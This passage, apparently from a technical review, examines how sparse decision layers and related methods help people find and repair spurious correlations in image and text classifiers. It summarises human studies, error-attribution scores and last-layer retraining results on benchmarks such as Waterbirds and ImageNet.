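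Five people did each task. Wong and colleagues discarded blank answers, kept the tasks that still had at least three answers, and decided each one by a majority vote weighted by confidence. They counted a pattern as spurious if it was in the surroundings.

Annotators could identify the shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one. Most of the patterns they named involved colour and shape. They also judged a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns to be spurious.

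The first result supports the claim that people can read the sparse layer's features more easily. The second is hard to interpret for debugging, because the sparse layer may rely less on surroundings or may fail to show some of the original's reliance on them. The number of spurious patterns found depends on both results. If the 20% is a relative increase, a spurious share one-sixth lower would cancel it out, and annotators would find no more spurious patterns per 1,000 pairs with the sparse layer than with the dense one. They would still have far fewer features to check for each class with the sparse layer.

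Wong and colleagues chose their definition of "spurious" because people can apply it easily, but it doesn't quite match what a designer worries about. Water is part of a snorkel's surroundings, but a classifier that uses water as evidence of a snorkel will usually be right. A pattern can also be part of the object and still be a bad reason for a prediction. If every fire engine in the training data were red, a classifier that recognised fire engines by colour would fail on a yellow one, but the annotators would mark "red" as part of the object.

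The design also leaves out any feature that only one class uses. This matters little on ImageNet, where a sparse layer with 20 features per class has about 20,000 weights spread over at most 2,048 features. It would matter a lot for the five-feature bird layer on frozen features, where most features are used for only one species.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) is a larger study that didn't use sparse layers. It reports judgments on five features for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, again with five workers per question. The workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious. These pairs involved 357 classes, and for 15 classes all five features were judged spurious. The paper also checks whether the patterns hold beyond the few strongest images, using the 260 training images of a class with the highest values for the feature, a fifth of the usual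 total. People can evidently find many candidate spurious correlations by inspecting a few important features of an ordinary layer, so a list of correlations found with a sparse layer doesn't show that sparsity was necessary.

Automatic methods can narrow the candidates. Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, train a small model for each class to predict when a ResNet-50 will be wrong, and treat the features this model relies on as the reliable ones. They then compare a map of where those features appear with a map of what drove the classifier's prediction, and flag the image if the two differ enough. The cases they found include tennis courts for "racquet" and railway tracks for "train".

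Dammu and Shah's method flagged roughly 35–40% of each test set. Many of the flags repeated the same few associations, so a person can settle a large number of them with one decision. But Dammu and Shah left measuring how many flagged cases people would confirm for future work, and without that figure it's hard to say how much labour the method saves.

### From a correlation to a harmful one

An annotator who marks a fence behind a ballplayer as spurious is judging the photograph and has not tested how the classifier uses the fence. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) criticises large searches of ImageNet for this reason. In earlier work, the effect of noise on accuracy did not differ significantly between supposedly spurious regions and the object's regions. That left it unclear whether the spurious features were harmful, which the 2023 paper defines as being enough on their own to make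 the classifier predict the class.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* tests a classifier by showing it images that contain the spurious feature but not the object. If the classifier labels a picture of an empty tennis court "racquet", the paper counts the feature as harmful. The paper also introduces Spurious ImageNet, a collection of such images that anyone can use to test an ImageNet classifier.

This standard is too demanding for some applications. A hospital tag that never produces a diagnosis of arthritis on its own could still change the diagnosis for one patient in twenty. For an audit, it seems more useful to measure how far the feature moves the score, and then how often it would change a decision.

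### Swapping words and backgrounds

Wong and colleagues also tested whether the features of a sparse layer can guide changes that flip a prediction. With the sentiment classifier, a program did this automatically:

1. Take a sentence that the classifier labels positive.
2. Find the features that count towards "positive" and have a word from the sentence in their positive word cloud.
3. Pick one of these features at random.
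4. Replace the word with a random one from the same feature's negative word cloud.

In one case, replacing "likable" with "irritating" in "something likable about the marquis" lowered its score from 0.73 to 0.34. For features with negative weights, the two word clouds switch roles. On sentences where a swap was available for both layers, the swaps flipped 73.1% of the sparse layer's predictions and 52.2% of the dense layer's.

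This clear difference has little to do with spurious correlations. Replacing "likable" with "irritating" changes what the sentence means, so a perfect classifier should change its answer. The difference probably arises because the dense layer's word clouds are more mixed, so the replacement word taken from them sometimes isn't negative.

A flip also doesn't prove that the chosen feature caused it. A new word changes BERT's whole representation of the sentence, including features that nobody selected. Isolating one feature would require changing its value directly while holding the others fixed. A simpler control would insert random negative words from a dictionary. If these also flipped about 73% of the predictions, choosing words from the word clouds would have had no advantage.

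The image edits address the question more directly. Annotators had marked "chainlink fence" as spurious for ballplayers and "water" as spurious for snorkels. Wong and colleagues took photographs from other classes, manually selected the region to change, and blended in a fence or water from an internet image search. The sparse classifier then labelled the images with fences "ballplayer" and those with water "snorkel".

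They write that adding such patterns consistently changed the sparse layer's prediction, and changed the dense layer's "in some cases". They give no rates, and the pictures in the paper are representative examples, so the edits show that these shortcuts exist but not how common or strong they are. The phrase "in some cases" suggests that some of the faults were specific to the sparse layer.

Pasting in a new background also covers the old one and leaves visible edges, either of which could lower the score of the correct class. One control is to paste something irrelevant, such as a brick wall, into the same region. If the prediction changes to "snorkel" for 40 of 100 photographs with water and for 3 with bricks, about 37 of the changes are due to water.

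### What a short list can miss

Wong and colleagues show that the spurious correlations they report are real. They can't show what share they missed, because they planted none and nobody knows the full list. There are several reasons to expect that they missed some.

The elastic net may drop a spurious feature that the dense layer uses, in which case an audit of the sparse layer would miss the fault. Suppose white plumage and open water appear together in nearly every training photograph of a gull, so that either feature alone is almost enough to identify one. The dense layer might give each feature a weight of 0.3, while the sparse layer gives plumage 0.6 and water nothing. The sparse layer's feature list for "gull" then looks reasonable. But on a photograph of a crow over the sea in which the water feature is three standard deviations above average, water adds 0.9 to the dense layer's gull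 score and nothing to the sparse layer's.

The sparse layer can just as easily keep water and drop plumage, in which case the reader will find the shortcut but overestimate how much the original model depends on it.

A designer can look for such cases among the features with zero weight in the sparse layer by picking out those that have a large weight in the dense layer and correlate strongly with a feature on the list. In the example, this would put water back on the list, but a longer list gives up some of the benefit of sparsity.

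Some shortcuts don't have a separate feature. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) scores how much individual neurons depend on spurious patterns. In convolutional networks like ResNet-50, some neurons encoded only a spurious pattern, while others combined one with a legitimate pattern. A clear set of purely spurious neurons was harder to find in vision transformers. When a feature mixes the two kinds of pattern, a person inspecting it may notice only the legitimate one.

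Looking only at the strongest examples makes this mistake more likely, and the ImageNet annotators saw just three per class. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) shows on synthetic data that images that give a neuron a middling value can reveal associations that the strongest images don't. The paper's method uses the output neurons, whose values are the class scores, so a designer could try it without choosing a feature. For example, the designer could check for water in photographs that get a moderate gull score but contain no gull.

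Shortcuts are hardest to detect when they hold in every image. If every gull in the collection is near water, the photographs cannot show whether the classifier has learned to recognize the bird or the water. Dammu and Shah acknowledge that their method may then mistake the shortcut for a reliable feature, and they suggest testing on a different dataset built for the same purpose. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy stays high even though the classifier depends on them.

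Sparse decision layers have an advantage over methods that start from a classifier's errors. A shortcut that works on every example in the available data causes no errors there, but the feature behind it can still appear on the list with a large weight. The reader may not object to it, though, because water in every photograph of a gull can seem natural.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

An experimenter who plants spurious correlations can count how many of them a method finds. The experimenter also has to check that the classifier learned each one, because a method shouldn't be penalized for missing a correlation that the classifier doesn't use.

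*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) does this for sound recordings, using a method that looks for concepts recurring across explanations of single predictions. The study planted five correlations, and in four cases the classifier learned the shortcut. The method described three of these clearly, but for the fourth, wind, it reported only a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers that had not learned a shortcut. Four shortcuts are too few to estimate a success rate, but the 2021 study has no result of this kind.

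The difficulty of such a test depends on which shortcut the experimenter plants. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) notes that earlier studies of text classifiers used extreme shortcuts, such as artificial words inserted into the training data. These are presumably among the easiest to notice, since artificial words don't normally appear in text such as film reviews. The paper therefore builds a dataset with milder shortcuts whose effect is known. It also notes that methods for highlighting the important words in a text often disagree about the same input, which makes it risky to use one such method to confirm another.

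Some of the reading can be automated when the features come from a sparse autoencoder. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, in a setting where a spurious pattern correlated with the label. Their method automatically identified spurious concepts among the autoencoder's features. Training the classifier not to rely on them raised its accuracy on the worst-off group of images to the ceiling, so the method must have found features that mattered. But this accuracy covers only the groups that the experimenters defined, so it can't show whether the method missed other shortcuts.

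Another way to confirm a suspicion is to change the representation instead of the image. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) rewrites CLIP's image representations as sparse combinations of named concepts and fits linear classifiers with an absolute-value penalty. It was tested on Waterbirds, which pairs land birds with land backgrounds and water birds with water. An ordinary linear classifier was right on 98% of land birds on land and 48% of water birds on land. Removing the background information raised accuracy on water birds on land to 60%. This confirms that the classifier was using the background. The remaining gap to 98% suggests that the intervention left some of that information behind or that the water birds were harder to recognise anyway.

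The same paper finds that photographs of camels in CIFAR-100 often show deserts, which is a fact about the dataset. As Păduraru and colleagues argue, methods that only count which concepts accompany which classes can't show whether a classifier has learned the association, and they can miss rare concepts that have a large effect. Inspecting a sparse decision layer at least starts from weights that a classifier uses.

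None of these studies gave people a sparse decision layer on ordinary deep features and counted how many planted shortcuts they found. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) introduces UrbanCars, a set of images with several planted cues that would suit such a test. A tester could fit a sparse layer to a classifier trained on these images and see whether all of the cues appear on the list or only the strongest. The paper also finds that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, so anyone auditing a real classifier has reason to read the whole list even after confirming the first fault, and to draw up a new list after every repair.

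## Tracing errors and repairing the classifier

When a classifier mislabels an image, the predicted class has a higher logit than the true one. Each logit is a sum over features, so the gap between the two is also a sum, and a reader can see how much each feature adds to it. For feature i with value fᵢ, Wong and colleagues compute

dᵢ = fᵢ (wₚᵢ − wₜᵢ)

where wₚᵢ is the feature's weight for the predicted class and wₜᵢ its weight for the true class. The scores of all the features, plus the difference between the two biases, add up to the gap.

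Suppose a photograph of a crow over the sea gets a logit of 5.1 for gull and 4.6 for crow. The water feature has a value of 2 and weights of 0.45 for gull and 0.05 for crow, so it adds 0.9 to the gull logit and 0.1 to the crow logit. Its score is the difference, 0.8. Setting the feature to zero leaves gull at 4.2 and crow at 4.5, so the classifier predicts crow. Zeroing any feature that scores above 0.5, the gap between the two original logits, would reverse the order of these classes. That doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. If tern had a logit of 4.55 and no weight on water, the classifier would predict tern.

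A feature can also score high because the classifier failed to detect it. If glare hides the crow's black plumage, the standardised plumage feature might have a value of −1.6. With a weight of 0.5 for crow and 0 for gull, it scores −1.6 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.8, the same as the water.

### How many errors come down to one feature

Wong and colleagues computed these scores for the robust ResNet-50, using the same sparse layer as in their study where people guessed the model's predictions. In 26% of the model's errors (5,673 images), setting the highest-scoring feature to zero changed the prediction to the true class. That feature differs from image to image, so there is no single faulty feature to delete.

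They put the share at over 30% in the paper's main text without naming a model, and their blog post, *Debuggable Deep Networks*, repeats that figure for sparse models in general. The figure may be for the ordinary ResNet-50, but neither text makes this clear. The 26% figure is safer to cite because it is reported with a model and a count.

Both figures are hard to judge without knowing how many correct predictions also depend on a single feature. Many errors have narrow margins, so removing almost any large contribution changes the outcome. The score also requires the true label, so it can explain a known error but can't detect a new one.

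### Can people see what went wrong?

Wong and colleagues then used 1,330 of the 5,673 images to test whether people could recognise the patterns responsible for the errors. Annotators saw an image and two feature visualizations, without class names. One visualization showed the feature that most favoured the true class. The other showed either the feature behind the error or, as a control, a feature drawn at random from all 2,048. Annotators marked which patterns matched the image and, if both did, which matched better.

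They saw the feature behind the error in 70.7% of the images and the random feature in 16.6%. They judged the feature behind the error a better match than the true class's top feature in 60.1% of the images, compared with 10.6% for the random feature.

In most of these cases, the feature responded to a pattern that people could also see, which a designer can use when repairing the classifier. In one example, the pattern was the red tips of maracas, and Wong and colleagues suggest adding training photographs of maracas without red tips.

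However, the control is weak because a random feature will often be barely active in the image, while the feature behind an error usually has to be strongly active to change the prediction. A fairer control would be an equally active feature with no weight for either class. If annotators also recognised that feature 70% of the time, the study would show only that a feature's visualization matches images that activate it.

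The study also doesn't show that the classifier, rather than the label, was at fault. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one label. If a photograph labelled "pier" also shows a bridge, a bridge feature correctly responds to it, and people who don't know the label may well find that feature the better match. Some of the 60.1% could therefore be due to faults in the labels.

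The result also covers only errors that one feature can explain. If the sample is typical, people could see the responsible pattern in about 18% of all the model's errors (70.7% of 26%).

### Pairs of classes that get mixed up

Some errors recur between the same two classes. Wong and colleagues measured confusion between each pair by finding the share of each class's images that the classifier assigned to the other, then taking the larger share. The classifier confused pairs more often when they shared more features in the sparse layer. The robust ResNet-50, for instance, confuses piers with suspension bridges at rates of 16% (8 of 50 test images) in one direction and 24% (12 of 50) in the other. A designer can examine the features the two classes share for clues about the cause.

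The error score tends to miss these features. Suppose one of them has a value of 3 and weights of 0.30 for pier and 0.28 for suspension bridge. It adds 0.90 and 0.84 to the logits, so its error score is only 0.06. But it raises both classes well above most of the others, and the choice between them then depends on the features they don't share. Someone debugging the error can use the error score to find which features tipped the decision, and look at the shared features to see why it was close.

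Shared features may not cause the confusion. Piers and suspension bridges look alike, which would make the two classes more likely both to share features and to be mistaken for each other. CHiQPM, which makes similar classes share four of their five features, is slightly more accurate than QPM, so sharing seems to do little harm when the remaining feature separates the classes well.

### Which errors a new set of weights can fix

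Oikarinen and colleagues went through the errors of their Label-Free model for ImageNet and found four kinds:

- The label is wrong or ambiguous.
- No concept in the layer separates the classes. Two species of snake, for example, may differ only in a fine pattern that is hard to put into words.
- A concept's score is wrong for the image.
- The scores are right, but the weights still favour the wrong class.

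The same division works for ordinary deep features. Only the last kind is a fault of the decision layer. When a score is wrong, a person can correct it for one image, as Oikarinen and colleagues did for a strainer that the model had labelled "poke bonnet". They changed the score for the concept "a hat" from 2.70 to zero, and the model then gave the right answer. But it would make the same mistake on a similar strainer, because the correction doesn't change how the model computes the hat score.

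To fix errors in the weights, they edited the layer by hand. They looked for a concept that was clearly present in the image and mattered for the true class but not the predicted one, such as "a green color" for a grasshopper that the model had mistaken for a cricket. They then raised the concept's weight for the true class by Δ and lowered it for the predicted class by the same amount. This reduces the gap between the two logits by 2Δ times the concept's score, so if the gap is 0.5 and the score is 2, any Δ above 0.125 puts the true class ahead of the predicted one.

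Five such edits, which changed ten weights, fixed 38 predictions on the validation images but broke 17, even though Oikarinen and colleagues chose concepts that they expected to have little effect elsewhere. Accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02% overall, and by 4.2 percentage points on the ten classes involved. These were the edits that turned out to help, so the gain on new images could be smaller. Hand editing seems best suited to fixing a single known mistake that matters a lot, followed by a check on held-out images.

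### Why deleting a shortcut often fails

If a reader finds that the gull classifier relies on water, the obvious repair is to set the weight for water to zero. Suppose the layer gives gull a weight of 0.5 on open water, 0.2 on flat horizons and 0.15 on white plumage. In a photograph of a crow at sea, water has a value of 3 and the horizon a value of 2, so they add 1.9 to the gull score. Setting the water weight to zero removes 1.5 and leaves the 0.4 from the horizon.

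Refitting the layer without water can make this worse. In the training photographs, a flat horizon predicts gulls almost as well as water did, so the refit may raise its weight to 0.6, and the horizon alone then adds 1.2. The elastic net selects features only by how well they predict the label, so it can shift weight from water to the horizon, which is the same shortcut in another form.

Deleting a feature can also leave the classifier unable to recognise a class. If water contributed most of the gull score, the weights on the remaining features may be too small for the classifier to recognise a gull at all.

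Enouen and Galhotra observed both problems when they asked six people to remove suspicious concepts from two kinds of classifier. One was PIP-Net, which learns between 100 and 200 image parts as its concepts. The other was Post-hoc CBM, which here used CLIP to score between 10 and 30 named concepts. The datasets were Waterbirds and MetaShift, another image collection with a known shortcut. The table gives accuracy (%) on the worst-off group, meaning the combination of class and background on which the classifier does worst:

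| Classifier and data | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then retrained | Retrained with new weights on images | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 55.6 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 87.3 | 89.3 |

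Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little but hurt Post-hoc CBM badly, probably because a model with so few concepts has few others to use. Ordinary retraining brought the shortcut back. In one case, the original model's top concepts for land birds included "forest" and "tree". After these were removed and the model was refit on the same photographs, "bamboo" was among the top concepts.

CBDebug, their own method, uses the removed concepts to decide how much each training image counts. A small classifier learns to tell real pairs of background scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If it gives an image probability η of being a shuffled pair, the image's weight is η/(1 − η). A water bird on water is typical of the real data, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. For a water bird on land, η might be 0.8 and the weight 4. CBDebug also blends pictures of the unwanted backgrounds into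 images with low weights, then retrains.

Reweighting seems to account for most of the improvement in Post-hoc CBM, where only the final layer changes. Post-hoc CBM did better on Waterbirds without the blended images, but results there varied by about 15 points between runs, so the difference means little. PIP-Net, whose whole network Enouen and Galhotra retrained, gained most from combining reweighting with the blended images.

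They also let a language model choose which concepts to remove, and tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. With these choices, CBDebug raised Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

### Refitting on balanced data

A more direct repair is to refit the layer on data in which the shortcut doesn't work. Kirichenko and colleagues call this deep feature reweighting. They train a network as usual, discard its last layer, and fit a new one to a small dataset in which every combination of class and background is equally common. Water then appears behind gulls as often as behind crows, so a weight on water no longer helps.

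The balanced set usually has far fewer examples than the network has features, so they add the lasso (L1) penalty to drop irrelevant features. To use more of the data, they fit the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights. The averaged layer can include any feature that appears in any of the ten fits, so it may be much less sparse than any single fit. Someone who wants a readable layer could instead run glm-saga once on a balanced set and compare the new feature lists with the old, though the result would be somewhat less stable.

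They tested the method with ResNet-50 on the two image tasks and BERT on the two text tasks. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is the presence of words like "never". All figures are percentages:

| Data | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
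| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

These are large gains for a method that does not change the extractor. They roughly match those of Group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training example. The average falls because the shortcut was useful on typical examples.

The method works because the network has usually learned the legitimate features as well. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on bird photographs in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test photographs but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

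However, new last-layer weights can't fix every error. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 21.4% of such images by shape. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them gave 81.4%. Both repairs lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 76.0% to 65.1% with the refitted layer and to 60.3% with the fully trained network.

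### Doing without group labels

Deep feature reweighting requires somebody to know the shortcut and label a set of examples for it. A sparse decision layer could help with the first part, since a reader who finds water on the gull list knows what to balance. Later methods try to avoid the labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, refit the last layer with more weight on examples that the original network predicts poorly. Within a class, an example's weight is proportional to

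exp(−γp̂)

where p̂ is the probability that the original network gave the correct class, and γ sets how strongly the method favours hard examples. With γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p̂ = 0.9. Gulls away from water are likely to be among the hard examples, but so are photographs with wrong labels.

More surprisingly, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reported that refitting on held-out data could help even when those data had the same imbalance as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), including two researchers from the earlier paper, re-examined this claim in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the refit, while holding the amount of data constant. Refitting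 gave a clear improvement only when the refitting data were better balanced than the training data.

They attribute the earlier gains to hidden differences in how the data were balanced. On Waterbirds, the earlier experiments had refitted on validation data, which is more balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks were unusually weak because the method used to balance the classes during training had harmed them. Qiu and colleagues' method also fits this account, since giving hard examples extra weight works much like adding minority examples. Refitting a sparse layer on another random slice of the same data is therefore unlikely to remove the shortcut.

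### When to collect new data

Balanced data can be scarce. The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 photographs, but the smallest of its four groups has only 56, so a balanced subset could have at most 224. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* warns that very few minority examples may be usable when data are limited and the shortcut is strong. A hospital that tags nearly every radiograph of arthritis may have almost no untagged ones to refit on.

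New examples are most useful if they break the correlation. A few hundred photographs of gulls in car parks and crows over the sea should improve the toy classifier more than thousands more of gulls over water. If the extractor already detects plumage, it is enough to add these photographs to the training data and refit the linear layer, which takes minutes.

If the extractor never learned the legitimate pattern, it has to be retrained as well. Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case using images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle in training, the network learned the digit, and even a decision layer fitted to balanced data could not reliably tell cars from trucks.

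## Testing whether the layer helps people

Every repair described so far starts with a person noticing that something is wrong. Testing whether a sparse decision layer makes this more likely requires experiments with people. These experiments can measure how well people predict what a classifier will do, name the pattern that a feature responds to, and find faults they haven't been told about.

For instance, someone who sees pictures of rippling blue textures can guess that the classifier will score a photograph of the sea highly without knowing that the classifier is meant to detect gulls or that relying on water is a mistake.

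### Guessing which image the classifier prefers

Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict the classifier's output. They picked 100 ImageNet classes at random and made ten tasks per class for each layer, dense and sparse, for 2,000 tasks in total. In each task, crowd workers saw visualizations of five features that the layer used for the class and each feature's weight, but not the class's name. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the patterns. The right answer was the photograph to which the classifier gave the highest probability for that class, regardless of what the photograph showed.

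The five features were drawn at random from those with a weight above 5% of the maximum. The photographs came from three ranges of the classifier's ranking for the class: the top 0.01%, the 98th to 99th percentile, and the 90th to 95th. With 50,000 test images, these are roughly ranks 1 to 5, 500 to 1,000, and 2,500 to 5,000. Five workers did each task, and a majority vote weighted by confidence decided the answer. Guessing would score 33.3%.

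| Tasks | Dense (%) | Sparse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.61 ± 3.09 | 63.02 ± 3.02 |
| Right image from the target class | 44.02 ± 5.02 | 72.22 ± 4.74 |
| Right image from another class | 30.64 ± 3.65 | 57.33 ± 4.00 |

Workers might have guessed the class from the visualizations and then looked for a photograph of that class. The bottom row helps check for this because it covers cases where the photograph the classifier scored highest for the class shows something else. The strategy works less well in those cases, yet workers with the sparse layer still chose that photograph 57% of the time. This doesn't rule the strategy out completely, since they could have picked whichever photograph looked most like the class they had guessed.

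The averages imply that the right image came from another class in about 62% of the tasks. That is surprisingly often, even for a classifier with 57.65% accuracy, because the right image was one of the five ranked highest out of 50,000. In the middle row, people did better than chance with the dense layer when the right image belonged to the class, so its features weren't meaningless to them.

### Which objections weaken the result

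The most serious problem is how the study presented the dense layer. Five features were at least an eighth of a typical list in the sparse layer, which averaged about 39 features per class, but only five of 2,048 features in the dense layer. This contrast is partly fair, since sparsity is meant to give people a short list. But anyone who had to understand a dense layer would start with the heaviest features rather than read five at random. In this network, the dense layer's ten heaviest features per class reach 29% accuracy on their own, and showing those might have narrowed the 27-point gap considerably.

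Voting raises the sparse layer's score above what a single worker would get. If each of five workers independently picked the right image half the time and each wrong image a quarter of the time, a simple vote would be right about 62% of the time. Real workers see the same images and tend to make the same mistakes, so voting probably helped less than this. But voting can't explain the difference between the layers, because it does little for workers who are close to guessing.

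The wide spacing of the photographs made the task easier with both layers, and workers with the dense layer still did little better than chance, so the comparison still holds. But the 63% figure is weak evidence of how well people can predict close cases, such as whether the classifier will label a photograph "pier" or "suspension bridge". The workers also ranked three images for one class instead of predicting a label, whereas someone debugging an error has to compare the lists of at least two classes for one image.

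Both layers used the same adversarially trained network, so its training can't explain the difference between them. Testing whether the result carries over to ordinary networks would require repeating the study on one, preferably with real photographs instead of the visualizations.

Using crowd workers as participants matters little for this task, because matching patterns to photographs takes no special training, and experts did no better than lay people in the similar test by Borowski and colleagues. It would matter much more in a study of debugging, where a participant has to know whether a shadow on a radiograph is a symptom or an artefact.

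### Putting a name to a pattern

An experiment can test whether people can name a feature and also predict what activates it. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people initially took part in a study of two autoencoder features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. For each feature, they described the pattern they saw in five photographs that activated it strongly. Then, in ten more photographs, half of them chosen at random, they marked how strongly they expected each of 16 patches to activate the feature. The analysis left out people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring how well people can predict a named feature, but it obscures how often people fail to name one, which a reader of a sparse layer needs to know.

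Most other studies of features test only whether people can name or recognise them. In *VITAL* (2025), for example, 58 people rated and described visualisations. Wong and colleagues' own annotators named patterns shared by two classes and recognised the patterns behind errors.

A name is also a claim about inputs that the person hasn't seen. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) shows how badly such claims can fail. In one film review, the word "memorable" contributed 0.48 to a classifier's positive score. Only 3.1% of more strongly positive words contributed at least that much, though a reader might expect all of them to. To get a rule that was right 90% of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which made the rule almost uninformative.

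A rule can be scored by its coverage (the share of cases it applies to), its validity (how often it is right) and its sharpness (how narrow its predictions are). In a sparse layer, the names people give the features need this kind of check, though the weights don't. "This feature responds to open water" is a generalisation from a few photographs, and the same three measures could show how good it is.

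### Huskies in the snow

The best-known demonstration that explanations can expose a fault is a 2016 experiment with LIME. The experimenters deliberately built a bad classifier by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students answered some questions, then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations.

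Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 people trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Nearly half the students had already identified the fault from the two mistakes, before they saw LIME's explanations. Every student judged a faulty classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also have made them suspicious of a sound one.

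### Finding a fault without a hint

Adebayo and colleagues filled most of these gaps by including both sound and faulty classifiers and by showing some participants only predictions. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), for participants who had been told about possible spurious signals and for those who had not.

| Participants saw | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
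|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the faulty classifier only when they saw the concept test and had a hint, rating it 2. Without a hint, they gave it a neutral 3 whichever explanation they saw. Adebayo and colleagues count this neutral rating as a failure, which seems right, because it won't stop anyone from deploying a classifier.

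Still, a rating of 3 is a point lower than the rating from people who saw only predictions, and Adebayo and colleagues mark the results for saliency maps and the concept test as statistically significant. The groups given those two explanations also rated the sound classifier a point higher than the faulty one. The explanations may have made some people uneasy without showing them what was wrong. The ratings don't support even that conclusion for the influential training images, since people who saw them also gave the sound classifier a 3.

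Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field, although Adebayo and colleagues describe the study as a test of these tools with practitioners. A study of professionals might have had different results.

They also measured false alarms by computer, without participants. On dog photographs with a planted tag, they compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For the saliency method used in the human study, the similarity was 0.76 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not, so someone looking at a highlighted tag would have had almost no way to tell the two classifiers apart.

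A sparse decision layer, which the study did not include, ought to do better here, because a tag feature with no weight for a class isn't on that class's list. But Adebayo and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment on house prices in which people could see a linear model's coefficients and still found it hard to spot its mistakes.

### A reply without human participants

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest. They replaced the human reader with a program. For each planted signal, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. The program learned from the explanations of 140 of these classifiers, then used the explanations of the other 60 to predict which of them relied on the signal. The score is the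 program's accuracy, so 50% means it found nothing useful in the explanations.

All the types of explanation scored above 50%. On pictures of simple 3D shapes, the program could use saliency maps to sort the classifiers correctly at least 98% of the time, even with pictures that did not contain the planted signal. The lowest score was 57%, for extracted concepts on the same pictures.

Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that the saliency maps for those pictures showed nothing a person could recognise as a sign of the fault. Their result is therefore compatible with the human study, because the maps contain information that people can't see. The program also had help that the uninformed participants lacked, since half of the classifiers it learned from relied on the signal it later had to detect. Someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for has no such set of classifiers to learn from.

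### Short lists of named concepts

No published study seems to have given people a QPM-type classifier and measured whether they found faults. The closest human studies use concept bottleneck models, which have short lists of concepts, but those concepts already have names.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, with 705 participants. Some people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and others told two species of sparrow apart. The classifiers used six concepts and a linear final layer, and were right on eight of the ten items each person saw. Participants received no help, the classifier's answer, the answer with its concepts, or the answer with concepts they could switch on and off to see whether the answer changed.

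| Help | Emails (% correct) | Sparrows (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83 | 83 |

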